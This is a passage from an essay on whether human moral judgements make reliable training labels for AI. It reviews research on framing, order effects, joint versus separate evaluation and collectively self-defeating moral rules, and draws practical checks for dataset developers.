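The third round is weaker evidence than it seems for the researchers' conclusion that most of the changes were not based on reasons. If answers vary at random around a fixed usual answer, half of all changes should be undone the next time, however stable the person is, whereas almost none should be if people change their minds for good. The published figures show that about 12% of ratings changed sides between the second and third rounds, and that the odds of changing were five times as high for earlier switchers, which puts their rate at around 32%. This implies that very roughly a third of changes were undone, which suggests a mixture of noise and lasting change. Some of the lasting changes may have had reasons that people could no longer recall, and others may have had none.

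When a labeller like Ana gives two different answers, a developer can show her both and ask which she now accepts and why. If she gives a reason, applies it to similar cases, and gives the same answer weeks later without a reminder, the new label should replace the old one. Her explanation might also show that the description was too short. Perhaps on Monday she pictured a friend who rarely calls, and later one who calls all day. Then both labels could be right, and the dataset would need two items instead of one.

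### Changing the order or the wording

In a retest, researchers ask people the same question again to see whether their answers change. In a framing experiment, they change the description of a case, but not the facts, to see whether the verdict changes. They also often test whether verdicts depend on which case people see first.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half of the participants read whom an action would save and half read whom it would kill, but the outcomes were identical. The wording strongly influenced their decisions. A second study varied the order of the dilemmas. Order affected the answers in one series, which contained a single kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two others.

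Even professional philosophers' judgements can depend on the order in which they see the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested philosophers on pairs of cases that included versions of the trolley problem. In Push, someone stops a runaway boxcar from killing five people by pushing a man in front of it. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. Schwitzgebel (2015), in a reply to critics, reports that 73% of philosophers rated the two cases as morally equal when they saw a case like Push first, compared with 54% when they saw Switch first.

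The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect is often taken to imply that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, so it treats Push as worse than Switch. Of the philosophers who had seen Push first, 46% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who had seen Switch first.

Critics objected that people may learn something from the first case that rightly affects their view of the second, or that the philosophers had no settled opinion to report. To address some of these doubts, Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a larger study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Across both groups, 45% rated Push and Switch as equal when Push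 came first, and 24% did when Switch came first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, even those who said they already had a stable opinion.

Half of the participants were told to reflect, consider other ways of describing each case, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the other participants. Reflection made people less likely to rate the two trolley cases as equal (39% against 54%), but it did not reduce the effect of order. So asking labellers to think harder may change their verdicts without making them more consistent. The earlier finding about principles did not replicate, as 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Push or a similar case came first and 59% did when Switch came first.

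The wording effects were larger. Participants read about a disease expected to kill 800 people, or a similar nuclear accident. They chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the options described how many would die. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

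Each participant saw both wordings, one for each disaster, and their second answers moved towards those that other people had given to the opposite wording. This is evidence against one defence of these answers, that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better under that wording. If the answers differed only because the wordings meant different things to people, the order should not have mattered.

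Expertise may still help in some cases. *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, describes a 2020 study by Wiegmann and Horvath in which the disease wording influenced philosophers, but they seemed less susceptible than other people to four other framing effects.

Across the wider literature, the average effect is much smaller than in the disease problem. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) combines 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described options by either their good or their bad outcomes. When different people read each version, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Some changes of wording matter even less. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked about 15 cases using "wrong",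 "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy" and found only small effects. A developer should probably worry more about how an item describes the outcome than about which of these words the question uses.

### How many judgements survive a new description

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote several of these studies, has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that an effect can be real and still leave most judgements unchanged. In one experiment she reviews, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Of the people who first read a version where the buyer was a stranger, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who first read the version with a friend. From this difference of 22 percentage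 points, she estimates that 78% of people would have given the same verdict in either order. Across the significant effects in her review, this estimate averaged 80%.

Demaree-Cotton thinks that 80% is probably good enough for some initial trust in a moral intuition, and notes that Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unreliable belief had a 45% chance of error. This is a good reply to the claim that framing makes moral judgements worthless. It also gives developers a reason not to discard a whole dataset just because some of its labels depend on the wording.

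However, her method gives the highest possible share of unchanged judgements, because it assumes that everyone who switched did so in the same direction. In the car example, as many as 34% of people could have switched from "worse" to "not worse" while 12% switched the other way. The totals would be the same, but only 54% would have kept their verdict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue more generally that experiments which show each version to different people cannot accurately measure how many judgements change, so they tested the same people with different versions.

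Her review also leaves out studies that asked what people would choose or what someone should do but didn't make clear that the question was moral. This excludes Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiments and the original disease problem. That is reasonable if the subject is moral belief, but many AI datasets ask people to choose between outcomes, so the excluded studies may be more relevant to them. Even when people's verdict stays the same, its strength may change. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that this effect also needs to be taken into account, and it would matter for any dataset that records how wrong an act seems.

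A judgement that survives every rewording can also be wrong, because a prejudice can be stable. For training, an effect of wording is worse than random noise of the same size. If Ana sometimes answers at random, asking her several times will reduce the error, but when every labeller reads the same slanted description, asking more often or asking more people will only make the developer more confident in the slanted answer.

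Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less for everyday questions on which people have strong opinions, though she says this needs testing. A developer can test it by asking a sample of labellers the same question twice, a week apart, and rewording it the second time for a random half. If 10% of the labellers who see the same wording change their answer, and 25% of those who see the new wording do, the rewording accounts for about 15 of those 25 percentage points, and the other 10 are changes that would have happened anyway.

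## Checking whether separate judgements fit together

A labeller can pass every test of stability and still give conflicting verdicts. Whenever someone asks, Ana might repeat her 6 for ignoring a friend's call and her 4 for cancelling dinner, but just as reliably say that cancelling dinner is worse.

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) proposed testing for conflicts like this in legal judgements by taking two judgements that each seemed sensible when made separately and checking whether they still make sense side by side. Psychologists call it separate evaluation when people judge a case alone, and joint evaluation when they judge it beside another. In the strict sense, a judgement reversal occurs when comparing two cases directly changes how people rank them. Sunstein and colleagues also use the term for large shifts in judgement that may leave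 the ranking unchanged.

They argue that failures of this test are predictable because people judge a case against others of its own kind and have no shared rule for expressing blame as a number.

### Judging a case against its own kind

Most people would say that an eagle is large and a cabin is small, but nobody concludes that eagles are bigger than cabins. People compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings without noticing.

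Sunstein and colleagues think moral judgement works in much the same way. When someone reads about a case, they think of similar cases, and their outrage depends on how bad the act seems compared with those. Worse acts of other kinds have little effect because they don't come to mind.

This does no harm within a single category. People who judge two injuries separately will say that a child's extensive burns are severe and a sprained ankle is mild, and they will rank them in the same order side by side, because they had similar injuries in mind both times. It causes problems when the cases belong to different categories. A dinner guest who pushes the plate away and mutters an insult about the hostess may provoke more anger than an official whose misconduct does far more damage, because the guest's behaviour is terrible for a dinner party, while the official's may be ordinary for a political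 scandal. When people compare the two cases directly, they also consider that one kind of harm is usually much worse than the other, which neither separate judgement took into account.

This could explain Ana's answers. She may have rated the ignored call against other lapses in phone manners, most of which are trivial, and the cancelled dinner against other broken promises, some of which are serious. If so, her 6 and her 4 are both reasonable, but they are on different scales.

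### Turning blame into a number

The second habit causes trouble even when people agree about how bad each case is. In an earlier study, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade had asked different groups of people to judge companies whose products had injured someone. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, some rated how severely it should be punished, and others named a sum in dollars. A simple formula predicted the sums for 28 versions of these cases quite accurately:

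punishment in dollars = outrageousness of the behaviour × severity of the harm × translation factor

The first two terms give the strength of a person's wish to punish. The translation factor converts that wish into dollars, and it varies greatly from person to person. Sunstein and colleagues call this the translation problem.

To see how it can put awards in the wrong order, suppose one jury hears case A and another hears case B. The awards below come from an example by Sunstein and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented to fit them.

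| Case | Outrageousness | Severity | Translation factor | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, heard by the first jury | 5 | 4 | $50,000 | $1 million |
| B, heard by the second jury | 5 | 2 | $500,000 | $5 million |

Both juries would agree that A deserves twice as much punishment as B, since 5 × 4 is twice 5 × 2. If the first jury had heard both cases, it would have awarded $1 million for A and $500,000 for B. The second would have awarded $10 million for A and $5 million for B. But each jury heard only one case, so B, the less serious one, received five times as much as A.

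People can agree closely about blame and still produce results like these. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, recalls that one six-person group's ratings of injury cases predicted other groups' ratings well, even when the groups differed in income, age, race and education. The dollar awards were far less predictable. A group that rated an act 4 out of 6 for outrage might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. The same problem arises when people rate the brightness of lights on a scale with no upper limit and no reference point. One person may call two lights 10 and 2 while another calls them 40 and 8, though both mean that the first is five times as bright.

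Discussion does not solve the problem. In a study of about 3,000 people in six-member mock juries, discussion raised the awards. In 27% of cases, the jury's award equalled or exceeded the highest sum any member had favoured beforehand. When the juries used a scale from 0 to 8 instead of dollars, discussion made low ratings lower and high ratings higher.

The translation factor is not completely arbitrary. People award more against larger companies, presumably because a large company would hardly notice a small fine. But they have little else to guide them, and neither do legislators. Sunstein and colleagues compared the maximum fines in US law and found $7,000 for a serious breach of workplace safety rules and $25,000 for illegally importing a wild bird. Within each area, the penalties mostly rose with the seriousness of the offence. These were legal limits, not the fines agencies actually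 charged, and the researchers suspect that political pressure kept the safety fines low. But as far as they knew, nobody had previously put the penalties in one table to see whether they made sense together.

### The experiment with injuries and financial losses

To test whether comparison changes people's judgements, Sunstein and colleagues recruited 1,035 jury-eligible residents of Travis County, Texas. Each participant first judged one legal case and one public cause, each on its own. They then judged a second case and a second cause, each from a different category than the first, comparing each with the one they had already seen.

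Each pair of legal cases contained a physical injury and a financial loss. In one pair, a five-year-old swallowed most of a bottle of allergy pills and suffered permanent damage to her respiratory system. The cap was labelled childproof, but the manufacturer had knowingly ignored the federal rules for using that label. In the other case, a carmaker sold 1,000 repainted cars to a leasing company without mentioning the new paint. Both companies made about $150 million a year, and in both cases another jury had already awarded $500,000 in compensation. Each pair of public causes contained a threat to people and a threat to nature, such as skin cancer among farm workers and pollution where dolphins breed.

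The median award for injury, averaged over three cases, was $1 million when people judged the injury cases alone and $2.25 million when they judged them after a financial case. The awards for financial losses did not change significantly. The public causes followed the same pattern, with people offering more to protect human health when they had first considered an environmental cause.

A third of the participants used rating scales instead of dollars, and their answers shifted in the same way. On a rating scale, the shift might only reflect how people used the words, as with the large eagle and the small cabin. But a dollar is supposed to have the same value in every case, so the shift in dollars is better evidence that comparison changed how much punishment people wanted.

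However, the experiment does not show individuals changing their minds. One group judged an injury alone and a different group judged it second, and nobody went back to revise their first answer. The first answer may also have constrained the second. Someone who has just awarded $1 million over repainted cars, and thinks the child's injury is worse, has to award more than $1 million to be consistent, whatever they would have awarded otherwise.

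If this were the whole explanation, awards for financial losses would have fallen when they came second, but they didn't fall significantly. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the difference to people's known tendency to see a larger contrast when they compare the more striking item with the less striking one than when they do the reverse. If they are right, the result of a comparison depends partly on which case people see first.

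It is also unclear how far the finding applies to real courts. In *Is incoherence outrageous?*, a reply to three commentaries, Sunstein and his co-authors acknowledge that Theodore Eisenberg, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Martin Wells reached mixed conclusions after examining real punitive awards, though they say they have few significant disagreements with their critics.

### Schelling's puzzle about taxes and children

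Sometimes comparing two judgements shows that they cannot both be right, but not which one to give up. The economist Thomas Schelling demonstrated this to his students with a question about tax. He asked whether a family's tax reduction for having a child should be larger for the rich than for the poor, and they objected to the idea. He then pointed out that the same law could be written to treat having children as normal and charge childless couples extra. When he asked whether poor childless couples should pay as large a surcharge as rich ones, the students objected to that too.

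But a tax reduction for parents is the same as a surcharge on everyone else. Let *R* be the extra tax that a rich couple pays if it has no child, and *P* the extra tax that a poor couple pays if it has no child. The students' first answer requires *R* to be no larger than *P*, but their second requires *R* to be larger than *P*, so no tax system can satisfy both.

McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Framing and Taxation*, tested the puzzle on 49 people recruited online. One of their tax schemes worked like this:

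| Couple's income | Tax with two children | Tax without children |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $33,000 |

Some screens described the difference as a bonus for parents, worth $1,000 to the poorer couple and $3,000 to the richer one. Others described it as a surcharge of $1,000 or $3,000 on childless couples. Participants judged several such schemes. When the couples had one earner, 19 of the 49 participants judged on average that the bonuses gave too much to the rich and that the surcharges took too much from the poor. Only 1 showed the opposite pattern. For couples with two earners, the numbers were 13 and 1.

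Traub's earlier study of 219 employees of German companies did not find the effect, so the effect may depend on the people or the questions. But it can occur in people who make policy. *All's fair in taxation* (Kuehnhanss and Heyndels, 2018) found it among 608 local politicians in Flanders, who gave poorer families more for having children when the question was about benefits, and richer families more when it was about taxes.

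Unlike the answers swayed by wording in the disease problem, each answer here follows from a principle that many people would defend on reflection. One principle is that the state should help poor families, and the other is that the rich should pay more. McCaffery and Baron suggest that people apply whichever principle the description makes most obvious and ignore the rest. Their participants saw both descriptions in one session, on separate screens and in random order, and still answered inconsistently. Similarly, a labeller like Ana, working through a long queue of items, may see two conflicting cases within ten minutes of each other and never compare them.

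### Harmful trade-offs, alone and together

*Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) studied decisions in which preventing a great harm means causing a smaller one. In one problem, 600 children will die in an epidemic unless an official has them vaccinated, but the vaccine will kill 480 of them. In another, 20 species of fish will die out unless an official opens a dam, which will kill 16 other species downstream. One official acts, and another refuses because he does not want to kill. Forty-eight students rated their approval of such decisions from 1 to 8, seeing only one official's decision at a time.

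Bartels also asked which harms the students thought no benefit could justify, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. Psychologists call such a commitment a protected value. On problems where students had no protected value, their approval averaged 5.39 for causing the harm to prevent a larger one and 4.17 for refusing. Where they had one, the averages were 4.30 and 4.07. So students who said no benefit could justify the harm still approved of causing it about as much as they approved of letting the larger harm happen.

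About two months later, 32 of the students came back and rated both officials' decisions on the same page. This time they clearly preferred acting to refusing in all seven problems, and having a protected value no longer reliably weakened that preference. Students with a protected value approved of refusing slightly less than the others did (3.55 against 3.96). Bartels suggests that people who care most about not harming something may also care most about how much of it survives.

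Acting already had the higher average when students judged the decisions separately, and the gap widened when they compared them, so this is not a judgement reversal in the strict sense. The comparison always came second, after students had seen every problem twice, once with each official, so some of the change may have come from the earlier session.

Comparison may not have given the students any new information about the vaccine, since the description of the official who acts contained both numbers, 600 and 480, even when shown on its own. Seeing the two decisions together may have made students notice a difference they had overlooked, or it may have drawn so much attention to the totals that they neglected a rule they still believed in. We can't tell which from the ratings. This matters because some utilitarian philosophers use comparisons of this kind to argue that intuitions against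 causing harm are mistakes.

The problems can also differ morally in ways the totals don't show. All the children the vaccine kills would have died in the epidemic anyway, so vaccinating leaves none of them worse off. The fish downstream would have survived if the dam had stayed shut. Someone could reasonably approve of the vaccine and reject opening the dam, even though both reduce the loss from 100% to 80%.

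### Which way of judging deserves more trust

Sunstein and colleagues generally favour comparing cases. They think most people would, in principle, have more confidence in judgements they made with a wider view, and that judgements improve when they start to reflect the difference between an injury and a financial loss. This is persuasive for their legal cases, because few people who had seen both files would defend punishing the carmaker as severely as the company that ignored the safety rules.

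Sunstein and colleagues are much less sure that comparison can produce a complete and consistent ranking. Research on decision-making suggests that people often construct their preferences when asked, influenced by whatever is in front of them. If so, there may be no underlying system of moral intuitions to uncover by asking better questions. Different social groups may also rank categories of harm differently, even if they agree about the cases within each category. And a consistent system can still be unjust, for example if every penalty is three times too high. Sunstein and colleagues therefore recommend correcting the most obvious anomalies, and do not claim to know what full coherence would look like.

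They also reject the seemingly easy solution of showing jurors a few other cases for comparison. Any small selection would be arbitrary, and a lawyer could choose cases that push the award up or down. For example, the deaths of some buffalo seem minor compared with human deaths but serious compared with damage to plants.

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, goes further and argues that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable. Separate evaluation leads people to ignore features that they can't assess without a comparison. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes a standard example with two dictionaries. One has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other has 10,000 entries and is like new. People who see only one dictionary value the intact one more, because few of them know how many entries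 a good dictionary has. People who see both value the larger one more.

The second answer looks better informed, but it could still be a mistake. Someone who only looks up common words may never use the extra entries, but will see the torn cover every day. Sunstein argues more generally that comparison can give too much weight to a difference that hardly affects people's experience, or that stands out only because of which two options are compared. He concludes that the right method depends on the purpose of the judgement. Considering all the relevant options at once would often be better than either method, but it is rarely feasible. In a commentary on the legal work, Mark Kelman had also argued that people may often judge better without a global perspective.

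So a joint judgement should not automatically replace a separate one. For the phone assistant, the company may need to know how annoyed a friend will be by an ignored call. The friend will experience the ignored call on its own, so a separate judgement is probably the better guide. But if the assistant has to choose between ignoring the call and cancelling a dinner, it needs a comparison of the two, and separate ratings may put them in the wrong order.

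Developers can also test whether someone's ranking of two acts holds when other acts are added to the list. If Ana still ranks cancelling dinner as worse than ignoring the call when the list also includes a forgotten birthday and a lie about being ill, developers can be more confident in her ranking. If the order of the two keeps changing with the rest of the list, she may have no settled ranking.

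### What this means for labels collected one at a time

The experiments on awards and taxes did not involve AI datasets, but many AI datasets also use separate evaluation, asking people to judge one item at a time. The same problems are likely to arise there, although the shifts may be smaller because the everyday cases in the Norm Bank and ETHICS are less dramatic than poisoned children. The workers for ETHICS wrote scenarios in closely matched pairs. This offers only limited protection, because two nearly identical scenarios usually belong to the same category, where separate judgements tend to fit together anyway.

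Right-or-wrong labels hide the problem without solving it. If Ana labels both ignoring the call and cancelling dinner "wrong", her labels don't conflict with any later comparison of the two, but an assistant that has to choose between them still needs to know which is worse.

With numerical ratings, the two habits of mind need different remedies. If labellers differ only in how they use the numbers, the developer can describe the points on the scale in words and give everyone the same reference case, such as counting failure to return a borrowed book as a 3. Collecting more ratings of each item also helps, because harsh and lenient ratings partly cancel out.

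None of this is likely to stop people from judging each case by comparison with others of its kind. The punishment scale in the Texas experiment ran from 0 to 8 with verbal labels, and the ratings still shifted. Adding raters will not help much either, because most will think of similar comparison cases and err in the same direction.

Developers therefore need some direct comparisons, but they can't collect them all, because a dataset of 10,000 items contains 49,995,000 possible pairs. A practical check would use a few hundred pairs from different categories, choosing those whose average ratings imply a clear order. Half the labellers would compare the two cases in each pair directly, and the other half would rate them separately again. Suppose the direct comparisons contradict the original order 30% of the time, while the new ratings contradict it 12% of the time. The switch to comparison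 would then account for about 18 of the 30 percentage points, and the remaining 12 would reflect ordinary inconsistency and differences between raters.

The developer should vary which case comes first and pair each item with several others, so that no single contrast determines the result. Labellers should also be able to revise their earlier ratings after the comparison, which the participants in Texas could not do. If Ana lowers her rating for the ignored call after seeing the cancelled dinner, she probably regards the first rating as a mistake. If she keeps both ratings and still says the dinner is worse, the developer should ask what she took the scale to mean. The dataset should keep the separate rating, the comparison, and the other case she saw, so that people can later tell whether an unusual pairing produced her answer.

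## Following everyday judgements to results people reject

Even if Ana's labels for the phone assistant are stable and consistent with each other, following them could still make her lose a week's work. Retests and side-by-side comparisons can't reveal this problem, because it arises only when someone acts on the labels.

Philosophers and psychologists have described several judgements that seem sound case by case but lead to results that seem unacceptable. There is evidence that people who make some of these judgements also reject the results, but for other judgements there is only an argument that people should reject them.

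### Parents who put their own children first

Most people think that parents should give their own children priority over strangers. A parent shouldn't save their child from a bruise instead of saving a stranger's life, but most people think a parent should prevent harm to their own child even if they could instead prevent a somewhat greater harm to someone else's. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that this judgement can defeat its own purpose.

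Suppose that Ana has a daughter, Ben has a son, and each child is about to catch two illnesses, one lasting two days and the other three. Ana can prevent either her daughter's two-day illness or Ben's son's three-day illness. Ben can prevent either his son's two-day illness or Ana's daughter's three-day illness. They have no way to communicate. (In Parfit's own version, there is simply a lesser and a greater harm.)

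| | Ben protects his son | Ben protects Ana's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana protects her daughter** | Daughter ill for 3 days, son for 3 | Daughter ill for 0 days, son for 5 |
| **Ana protects Ben's son** | Daughter ill for 5 days, son for 0 | Daughter ill for 2 days, son for 2 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana's daughter will be ill for two fewer days if Ana protects her, and the same is true of Ben and his son. So if both parents do what most people think they should, each child will be ill for three days. If each parent had protected the other's child, each child would have been ill for only two. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better for itself by not cooperating, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do.

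A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would object that there is more illness overall. Parfit objects instead that even a parent who cares only about their own child has to regard the outcome as worse, because that child is ill for longer. He calls a moral theory directly collectively self-defeating if people achieve their own moral aims less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does.

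Parfit thinks cases with two parents are rare but versions with many people are common. For example, poor fishermen can each feed their children slightly better by catching as much as possible, but if they all do this, fish stocks decline and all the children are much worse fed than if everyone had limited their catch. Governments that put their own citizens first can end up in the same position.

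The problem extends beyond favouritism. *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton, 2020) discusses a case by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which Charlie and Debbie each have an urge that will lead them to kill three children. Each has a drug that can prevent either one of their own killings or two of the other person's. If each person's duty is to kill as few people as possible, each should take their own drug, and each will then kill two children. If they treated each other, each would kill only one.

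Parfit proposes a revision for such cases. Ideally, everyone should do what best achieves the moral aims of each, so Ana and Ben should protect each other's children. If some people won't cooperate, a person should still cooperate when they believe that at least *k* people will, counting themselves. *k* is the smallest number of people who, by cooperating, would make their own children better off than if nobody cooperated.

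Suppose that ten parents can each give $40 towards a playground, and each gift makes the playground worth $10 more to every family's children. If *m* parents give, each contributor's children gain 10*m* − 40 dollars. With four gifts, contributors only break even, so *k* is 5. If all ten give, every family gains $60, but a parent who keeps the money while the other nine give gains $90. Whatever the others do, giving leaves a parent's own children $30 worse off, which is why Parfit thinks that parental love alone won't lead people to contribute and that morality has to require it.

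Parfit accepts that love will sometimes prevent parents from following the revision. If Ana and Ben each had four children in mortal danger, and could save either one of their own or three of the other's, they might be unable to let their own child die. They would then save two children when they could have saved six. Parfit thinks it is better on the whole that parents love their children this much, even when it has this result.

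### Objections to Parfit

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, endorses Arthur Kuflik's objection that common sense already contains the rule Parfit wants to add. On this view, common sense already requires the fishermen to try to agree on a limit, and condemns as unfair anyone who keeps overfishing while enough of the others hold back. Parfit later granted the point. The objection is a good defence of ordinary morality as a whole, but not of a dataset that contains only part of it. If labellers answer questions about what parents owe their children but none about fair shares, a model may learn the priority parents give their own children without learning its limits.

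Adams also points out that the argument applies only when cooperation would be better for everyone's children. He thinks that in most real conflicts, favouring one's own children probably helps some families and harms others. That may be unfair, but it isn't self-defeating. Gruzalski (1986), in *Parfit's unified theory of morality*, similarly excludes duties that concern how well someone does compared with others. If every parent wants their child to come first in the class, cooperation can't satisfy them all.

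Adams also objects that people will never follow a moral theory perfectly, so it hardly matters what would happen if they did. He thinks bad results from teaching and publicly encouraging a moral code would be more serious. This is reasonable for people but less so for software, because a company can install the same assistant on a million phones. Suppose every copy redials a busy clinic each second to get its owner an appointment. This would help any one owner if the other copies didn't do it, but when they all do, the line jams and everyone waits longer.

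The argument also depends on people's moral aims being outcomes that they can achieve more or less fully. Adams replies that some aims concern only how to act now. A doctor may be committed to doing what is best for the patient in the room, even if earning money for better equipment would help more patients later. If so, a worse overall result doesn't show that the doctor has failed by their own standards. This reply applies better to promises and professional duties than to Ana's case, since she mainly wants her daughter to be well.

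Cooperation can also be a mistake. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) uses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A human and an alien that values only paper clips must choose separately whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they save two billion lives and two paper clips, and if neither does, they save one billion lives and one paper clip. But whatever the alien does, the human saves a billion more lives by not cooperating. Chappell suggests that cooperation may matter only as a means to worthwhile goals. This doesn't weaken the case for Ana and Ben cooperating, since the health of both children is worth protecting.

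The table shows that both children end up worse off. Parfit argues that parents should change their view, but he gives no evidence that they would. Some might accept the revision, while others might regret the result and still think they were right to protect their own child.

### Cars that would kill their passengers to save others

Researchers have asked the same people about a moral judgement on driverless cars and about living with its result. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents. Most questions were about a car that can save pedestrians only by killing its own passengers.

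| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should it sacrifice its passenger to save pedestrians, from 1 to 100 of them? | 23% approved when it would save one, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely would you be to buy the car, from 1 to 100, if you imagine riding with a family member? | Median of 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
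| 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for buying one |
| 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice, from 0 to 100? | Average of about 40 in the most favourable scenario |
| 393 | How likely would you be to buy a driverless car, with and without such a law? | Median of 21 with the law, 59 without it |

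The third and fourth surveys are the most informative, because the same people gave their moral view and said what they would buy. Participants in the third survey still tended to approve of the sacrifice when they imagined a family member in the car, with an average rating of about 60 out of 100, but they didn't want to own the car. Participants in the fourth rated such cars as highly for other people to have as they did for morality, but gave them fewer points when asked about buying one.

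Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is safer still in a car that protects its passengers while other people's cars minimise deaths. A law could solve the problem by requiring every car to minimise deaths, but most participants opposed one, and it might deter people from buying driverless cars. For example, if switching to driverless cars prevented 1,000 deaths a year and the law prevented another 10, the law would take a century to make up for the lives lost by delaying the switch by a year.

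The reluctance to buy seems to depend on who else is in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), a later review that covers the same results, finds that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths. It adds that most cars carry only one person. So the third survey is better evidence about family cars than about cars in general.

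These answers don't contradict each other. Someone can think it would be right to give half their income to charity and still not do it, or approve of a sacrifice but not trust a government to require it. Still, the surveys show that people who endorse a rule may refuse to live under it, which a developer wouldn't learn from the Moral Machine's dilemmas alone. But the participants were predicting what they would buy in 2015, when few of them could have ridden in a driverless car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinion may change.

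### Limits on doing harm and the distant future

Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to prevent the same harm. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, try to show that this view, combined with some facts about cause and effect, rules out almost everything people do. The argument has six premises:

1. Almost everything a person does has many effects that nobody can foresee.
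2. The person has no more reason to expect benefits than harms among these effects.
3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.
4. The reasons for providing a benefit are not stronger than the reasons for allowing one, or at least not by nearly as much.
5. When people don't know what an act will lead to, they should weigh each possible outcome by its probability.
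6. The unforeseeable effects matter more, in total, than the foreseeable ones.

It seems to follow that people should do as little as possible, so that later harms are ones they allow rather than do.

MacAskill and Mogensen support the first premise with the example of a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The trip slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is conceived. That child will affect other people's lives, including when they conceive, so the changes multiply. Some of the new people will cause car crashes. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so each extra motorist has roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal one. Over the centuries, the trip for milk may cause many deaths and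 prevent about as many.

The third premise is the ordinary moral judgement. To show that it applies under uncertainty, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a sealed box of magic dice. Anyone who shakes the box gets a dollar, but a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. Most people who accept the usual limits on doing harm would refuse to shake it, even if the two results were equally likely. For the fourth premise, they imagine someone with a vial of medicine who can save one person with it or let somebody else use it to save five. It would be wrong to insist on saving the one just to be the person who helps.

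A simple calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose that a death someone causes counts *w* times as much as a death they allow, where *w* is greater than 1, and that saving a life counts the same as allowing someone else to save it. An outing has *n* remote effects, each equally likely to be a death or a life saved. Staying at home leaves the same number of deaths and rescues to happen, but as things the person allows:

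value of going out = *n*(½ − ½*w*) + value of the milk

value of staying at home = *n*(½ − ½) = 0

If *w* is 2 and *n* is 1,000, the remote effects of going out count as a loss of 500 lives. The loss grows with every further effect, while the value of the milk stays the same.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that people should stay at home is absurd, and they use it to argue that something in ordinary morality has to change.

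### Replies to the paralysis argument

The most natural reply is that nobody has to consider effects they can't foresee. James Lenman defends a version of this view. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say which effects count as unforeseeable. If an effect counts as unforeseeable when its probability is below some fixed level, people could ignore a chance just below that level of killing one person, but also the same chance of killing a million, which is clearly unacceptable. This is a good objection to a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't rule out other ways of deciding which effects are unforeseeable.

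Another reply is that the driver doesn't do the later harm, because it comes about through other people's choices. MacAskill and Mogensen counter with the example of an arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator. The dealer is clearly involved in the harm, even though someone else carries it out. The comparison is not very close, since the dealer knows what the dictator will do and the driver can't predict any particular crash. People might reasonably hold that someone counts as doing harm through another person's choice only if they could have foreseen it.

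One could also justify the drive to everyone it might affect, because before the trip no particular person has more reason to fear harm than to hope for a benefit, and the driver gets some milk. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case by Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian if this is necessary to save more patients on board. They say that most people who accept limits on doing harm would think it wrong to buy the ambulance, even though it could improve everyone's chances of survival.

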